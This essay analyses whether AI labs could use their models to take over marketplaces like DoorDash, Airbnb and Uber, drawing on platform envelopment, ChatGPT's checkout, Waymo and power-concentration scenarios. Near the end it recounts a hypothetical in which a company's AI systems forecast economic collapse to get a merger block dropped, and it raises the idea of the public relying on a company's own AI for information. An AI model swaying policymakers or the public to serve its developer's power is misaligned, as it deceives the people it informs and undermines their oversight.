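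In a post, Amodei blamed scaling laws for AI's tendency to concentrate power. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) describes these laws as the pattern by which models improve as developers put more resources into them. Amodei thinks regulation can counter this tendency if it slows the leading labs more than their followers. His example was SB 53, a California AI law that Anthropic supported, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold.

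Amodei's claim is about power in general and doesn't mention delivery apps. A concentrated AI industry could leave other industries much as they are. For example, a few cloud providers rent computers to much of the economy, and most of their customers still run their own businesses.

### Bundling a marketplace into an assistant

A company with a popular product can use that product's customers to enter a market that network effects protect. Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne (2007), in *Platform Envelopment*, call this strategy envelopment. Their main example is RealNetworks, which had more than 90 percent of the market for streaming audio and video in 1998. Microsoft added a media player to Windows and the matching server software to its operating system for businesses, both at no extra charge. The player was not much better than Real's, but nearly all of Real's users already had Windows,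 and Real quickly lost its lead.

The strategy works best when customers can't buy the two products separately. Suppose people value an AI assistant and a delivery membership at anywhere from $0 to $20 a month each, and the two values are unrelated. If separate companies sell them, each earns the most by charging $10 and selling to half of the people. The assistant's maker then copies the delivery membership and sells the two only as a pair, for $20. Everyone who values the assistant at more than $10 prefers the pair to the delivery company's membership alone. The delivery company now sells to a quarter of the people instead of half, and a small price cut wins few of them back. The assistant's maker earns $7.50 per person instead of $5. Network effects then increase the delivery company's loss.

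This arithmetic assumes that the second product costs nothing to supply. That was nearly true of a media player, but every delivery needs a courier. The result also depends on how many of the assistant's users want the second product. If 100 people pay $20 for an assistant and only 20 of them would pay another $10 for delivery, a compulsory $30 bundle brings in $600 instead of $2,000. The maker could offer delivery as an optional extra, but then those 20 people can keep the assistant and go on using DoorDash.

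Bundling can help with the cold-start problem, though. *Platform Envelopment and Network Effects*, by Allen, Chandrasekaran and Gretz, describes two studies of video games in which more people bought a console when it could also do another device's job, such as playing films, and the number of games mattered less to sales. Similarly, people will open an assistant to ask about homework or a rash even if it lists only a few restaurants, so a marketplace inside it can survive being nearly empty for longer than a separate app could.

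Eisenmann and colleagues collected 42 examples of envelopment and judged how each had turned out by 2010:

| Outcome | Number of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker largely or fully displaced the target | 4 | Windows Media Player against RealPlayer |
| The attacker got in, but the target kept its position | 30 | Google Base against eBay |
| The attack failed or was going badly | 8 | Google Video against YouTube |

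The examples came from teaching cases and business magazines, so the proportions don't give the odds for other cases. Some targets that were still surviving in 2010 also collapsed later, such as the Symbian phone operating system. But the attackers, which included Google and Microsoft at their strongest, usually ended up sharing the market.

Amazon has tried something similar in food delivery. It began offering restaurant meals to its Prime members in 2015 and closed the American service in 2019. Since 2022 it has given Prime members a free Grubhub membership. Grubhub's owner bought the company for $7.3 billion in 2021 and agreed to sell it for $650 million in 2024. Grubhub had other problems, but access to Amazon's huge customer base was not enough for it to catch back up with DoorDash.

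In two of the failed cases, the attacker then bought the target. eBay bought PayPal after its own payment service failed, and Google bought YouTube. A very rich lab could likewise buy DoorDash, in which case network effects would have preserved the marketplace but not its independence.

#### ChatGPT's checkout

OpenAI's first attempt to sell goods inside ChatGPT is the best test so far of whether people who use an assistant will also shop through it. *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2025) reported the launch of the feature, Instant Checkout, in September 2025. It was a fairly modest form of bundling. The shops still handled delivery, returns and customer support, as Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) explains, so OpenAI needed neither stock nor warehouses. The feature started with Etsy's American sellers, and Shopify's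 merchants were to follow.

Six months later OpenAI changed course. Its *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) presented ChatGPT as a place to work out what to buy. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* quotes OpenAI's admission that the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility" it wanted. TechRound reported more bluntly that people researched products in ChatGPT but didn't buy them there. Shopify's president said only about a dozen of its merchants were using such AI tools.

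A dozen merchants is far below any plausible critical mass, but the shortage of shops can't be the whole explanation. Walmart is one of the best-known shops, yet an executive there said that shoppers were only a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they were sent to Walmart's website, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). This may be partly because the first version of the ChatGPT checkout couldn't handle a basket with several items.

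Walmart responded by putting its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Gemini, which lets it keep more control of the sale. Other companies still saw promise in selling inside the chat. Gap let shoppers buy its clothes directly in Gemini, and Retail TouchPoints' *AI Shopping Update* (2026) reports that Meta launched its own checkout the same week OpenAI pulled back.

OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and one of the best models, but couldn't turn them into a marketplace within six months. A first attempt may be a poor guide to later ones, and OpenAI has since launched its Dots agents. But a better model alone would not have supplied the missing merchants or the shopping basket.

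### Keeping the best model in house

A lab that sells its model helps its customers, including companies it might like to replace. Dylan Patel, the chip analyst, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that most of the value so far has gone to those customers. He gave a hypothetical example in which Jane Street, a trading firm that sponsors the podcast, makes $200 million a year from a megawatt of AI computing power and pays Anthropic $100 million for it. Anthropic might then do better to keep the megawatt and trade for itself.

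A lab might well be tempted to use its computing capacity for trading instead of selling it, but markets contain a limited number of pricing mistakes to profit from. If the first megawatt used for trading earned $200 million and each further one earned $10 million less, the eleventh would earn $100 million, the same as a customer would have paid for it. Anthropic was on course to have more than 5,000 megawatts by the end of 2026, so it would still sell nearly all of its capacity or use it for something else. A lab would also need capital, licences and market data before it could earn what Jane Street does.

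An AI lab has even less reason to keep a model private in food delivery. DoorDash handles almost 4 billion orders a year at its recent pace. If a better model saved 30 cents an order by planning more efficient routes, it would be worth about $1.2 billion a year to DoorDash. The lab could charge DoorDash for part of that saving without hiring any couriers.

The lab could instead start its own delivery company and use the 30 cents to undercut DoorDash. In the earlier model of two apps without network effects, that advantage would bring it 55 percent of diners if they had strong preferences between the apps (t at $3) and 80 percent if agents had weakened those preferences (t at 50 cents). A private model could therefore give the lab a decisive advantage once it had a full delivery network, but would do little to help it build one.

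The advantage would also disappear when other models caught up. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that the best models are "basically commodities" and that free ones lag by only a few months. If that is right, DoorDash could soon save nearly as much with another company's model. The argument would fail if one lab's lead kept growing.

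A comment under *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* suggests another reason to keep everything in one company. Large firms usually become slow because their people struggle to coordinate, which gives smaller rivals a chance. Copies of a single AI, or several AIs from one developer, might coordinate better with each other than with a competitor's. Each business the lab ran on its own AI would then help its other businesses run more smoothly, a kind of network effect. This is speculation, and outside companies could gain the same benefit if the lab sold them access.

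#### Why labs held models back in 2026

Labs did withhold some models in 2026, but the known reasons had little to do with entering other industries. Dylan Patel blamed safety concerns and regulation, and said in August that OpenAI wasn't using its Astra model widely even inside the company. He also complained that Anthropic had restricted some uses of Mythos, such as making other AI models run more efficiently. Whatever its purpose, that restriction could protect Anthropic from competitors, but it concerns competition between AI companies.

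The clearest example of commercial exclusivity suggests that a dominant AI company would sell access to its technology. According to Dylan Patel, Jane Street had an exclusive contract with OpenAI for a very fast version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI also used internally. OpenAI could have kept that speed to itself but instead sold privileged access to a customer.

He also believes that both leading labs have begun to give a larger share of their computing power to research. He infers this for Anthropic because its revenue growth slowed even though the company was adding more computing power each month. Slower demand could also explain this. In either case, the research goes into building the next model, not running a delivery company or a hotel website.

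A lab that withholds access also risks losing customers, because those who fear being cut off look for alternatives. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* argues that sudden rule changes by Anthropic, including a compulsory 30-day retention of customers' data, made developers wonder whether they could rely on any single supplier. A lab that began competing with its own customers would give them a much stronger reason to leave. The risk of losing customers protects DoorDash only while there is another good model to switch to.

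### Replacing drivers with machines

A new ride-hailing company normally has to attract riders and drivers at the same time. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, can buy its cars, so it only has to attract riders.

In San Francisco, Waymo competes with Uber through its own app. The research firm YipitData estimated that by spring 2025, less than two years after Waymo began charging for driverless rides there, it had about a quarter of ride-hailing bookings in the area it served. The price-comparison app Obi found that Waymo rides cost more that spring, averaging about $20, compared with about $15 for Uber and Lyft. Many riders evidently liked the driverless car enough to pay extra, though novelty may explain some of that.

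When Waymo opened in Austin and Atlanta in 2025, it chose to offer rides only through Uber's app, and Uber handled cleaning and repairs. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, said in May of that year that the average Waymo car in Austin completed more trips a day than 99 percent of the city's human drivers. The comparison favors Waymo, because many drivers work part-time and the cars can work longer hours than people. But it suggests that Uber could keep the cars busy from the start, which matters a lot because each one is expensive.

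Uber's human drivers are also useful at busy times. Suppose a robotaxi costs $80 a day whether or not it moves and earns $30 for each hour of work, after electricity and cleaning. A city needs 300 cars for most of the day and 1,000 for two busy hours. The extra 700 robotaxis would each earn $60 a day and lose $20, so human drivers who work only those two hours would be a better choice. If the cost of a robotaxi fell to $50 a day, each extra car would make $10 a day, and Waymo would need Uber less.

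How the profit is divided also depends on how many companies make good robotaxis. If there are several, Uber can threaten to send its riders to a competitor. If there is only one, that company can demand most of the profit, or do without Uber as Waymo did in San Francisco. These results come from early in Waymo's expansion and don't show which case will be more common.

Waymo's service in San Francisco shows that a network of people gives a marketplace little protection once a machine can do their job well. But a lab that leads only in general-purpose AI may find this hard to repeat. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and needed special sensors, detailed maps, depots and permits, and a better chatbot would not have let another company skip that work. Robots could also replace only some of a marketplace's users. A delivery robot can do a courier's job, but it still has to collect the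 meal from a restaurant, and no machine can replace a holiday cottage.

### What if AI can do nearly all work?

Most of these obstacles depend on people still doing much of the work. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, considers a future in which AI does most of it instead. It cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The same researchers gave 2116 as the date for automating all occupations, so these dates depend heavily on how the question was worded.

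Large projects need many willing people. Running Amazon takes about 1.5 million. The argument is that a company with enough capable AI could do without most of its staff, and so wouldn't have to persuade them that its plans were acceptable. No company today earns even 1 percent of world output, but if this company also had a temporary monopoly on the best AI, it could earn trillions of dollars a year and perhaps outgrow the rest of the world.

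#### Physical supply and trust

Some physical things would still be scarce, but their owners would not always be in a strong position. In the invented city from the earlier budget, a newcomer signed 1,000 restaurants for $5 million. Building 1,000 automated kitchens at $500,000 each would cost it $500 million. Even if robots cut construction costs by 90%, the kitchens would cost $50 million, and the company would do better to sign existing restaurants. It would start to replace them only when its own kitchens could make meals cheaply enough for the savings to cover the difference.

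Well-placed land is a more lasting obstacle, because nobody can build more beachfront. But it protects whoever owns the house, not Airbnb. An owner could list the same house on a lab's marketplace, or sell it to the lab.

Local trust would probably matter less than it does now. Hosts let strangers into their homes partly because Airbnb has years of reviews and will help if something goes wrong. A rich enough company could promise to pay for any damage, and hosts might accept that promise in place of a long record. Money would be less helpful if a city council refused to license the company.

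#### Who keeps the value?

Dylan Patel said the "one saving grace" in a world that otherwise seemed to him to be centralising is that customers keep most of AI's value. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, replied that this conflicts with his expectation that labs will use more of their computing power themselves, since they would do that only if it earned more inside the lab than outside. Dylan Patel conceded the point.

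The share of the gains that customers keep also depends on competition between labs. If Jane Street makes $200 million with one lab's model before paying for it, and could make $150 million with another lab's after paying, the first lab can't charge more than $50 million. If the second lab disappears and Jane Street would make only $20 million without AI, the limit rises to $180 million. Full automation would weaken many customers' bargaining position further, because the lab could do the same work without their staff or expertise.

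A lab would still gain from trading with owners of scarce things it couldn't cheaply replace. It would gain much less from trading with businesses that consist mostly of skilled staff, such as trading firms.

#### Could governments stop it?

Competition law has been slow to deal with bundling. The European Commission ordered Microsoft in 2004 to offer a version of Windows without its media player, long after Real had begun to lose its market. Few buyers wanted that version. Microsoft paid Real $761 million in 2005 to settle their disputes, but Real never regained its lead. If an AI lab's abilities doubled every few months, a case against it that took as long would probably end too late to help its competitors.

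Governments can also interrupt a leading lab's sales quickly, without first winning a court case. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department temporarily required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 worldwide.

80,000 Hours doubts that this power would last automatically. Governments now have a financial reason to look after their citizens, who pay taxes and do the work. If AI companies provided most of the tax revenue, governments would have more reason to look after the companies. 80,000 Hours imagines a president trying to block a merger that would give one company 60 percent of the computing power behind American AI. AI systems built by one of the merging companies forecast economic collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

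The analysis also gives reasons why power might stay spread out. AI may improve its own successors only slowly, which would prevent one developer from keeping a large lead. Voters, the press and nearly everyone who is powerful now would have a strong interest in resisting a single company, and ordinary regulation might be enough to share out the gains. But people can resist only if they notice what is happening, which would be harder if they got most of their information from the company's own AI.
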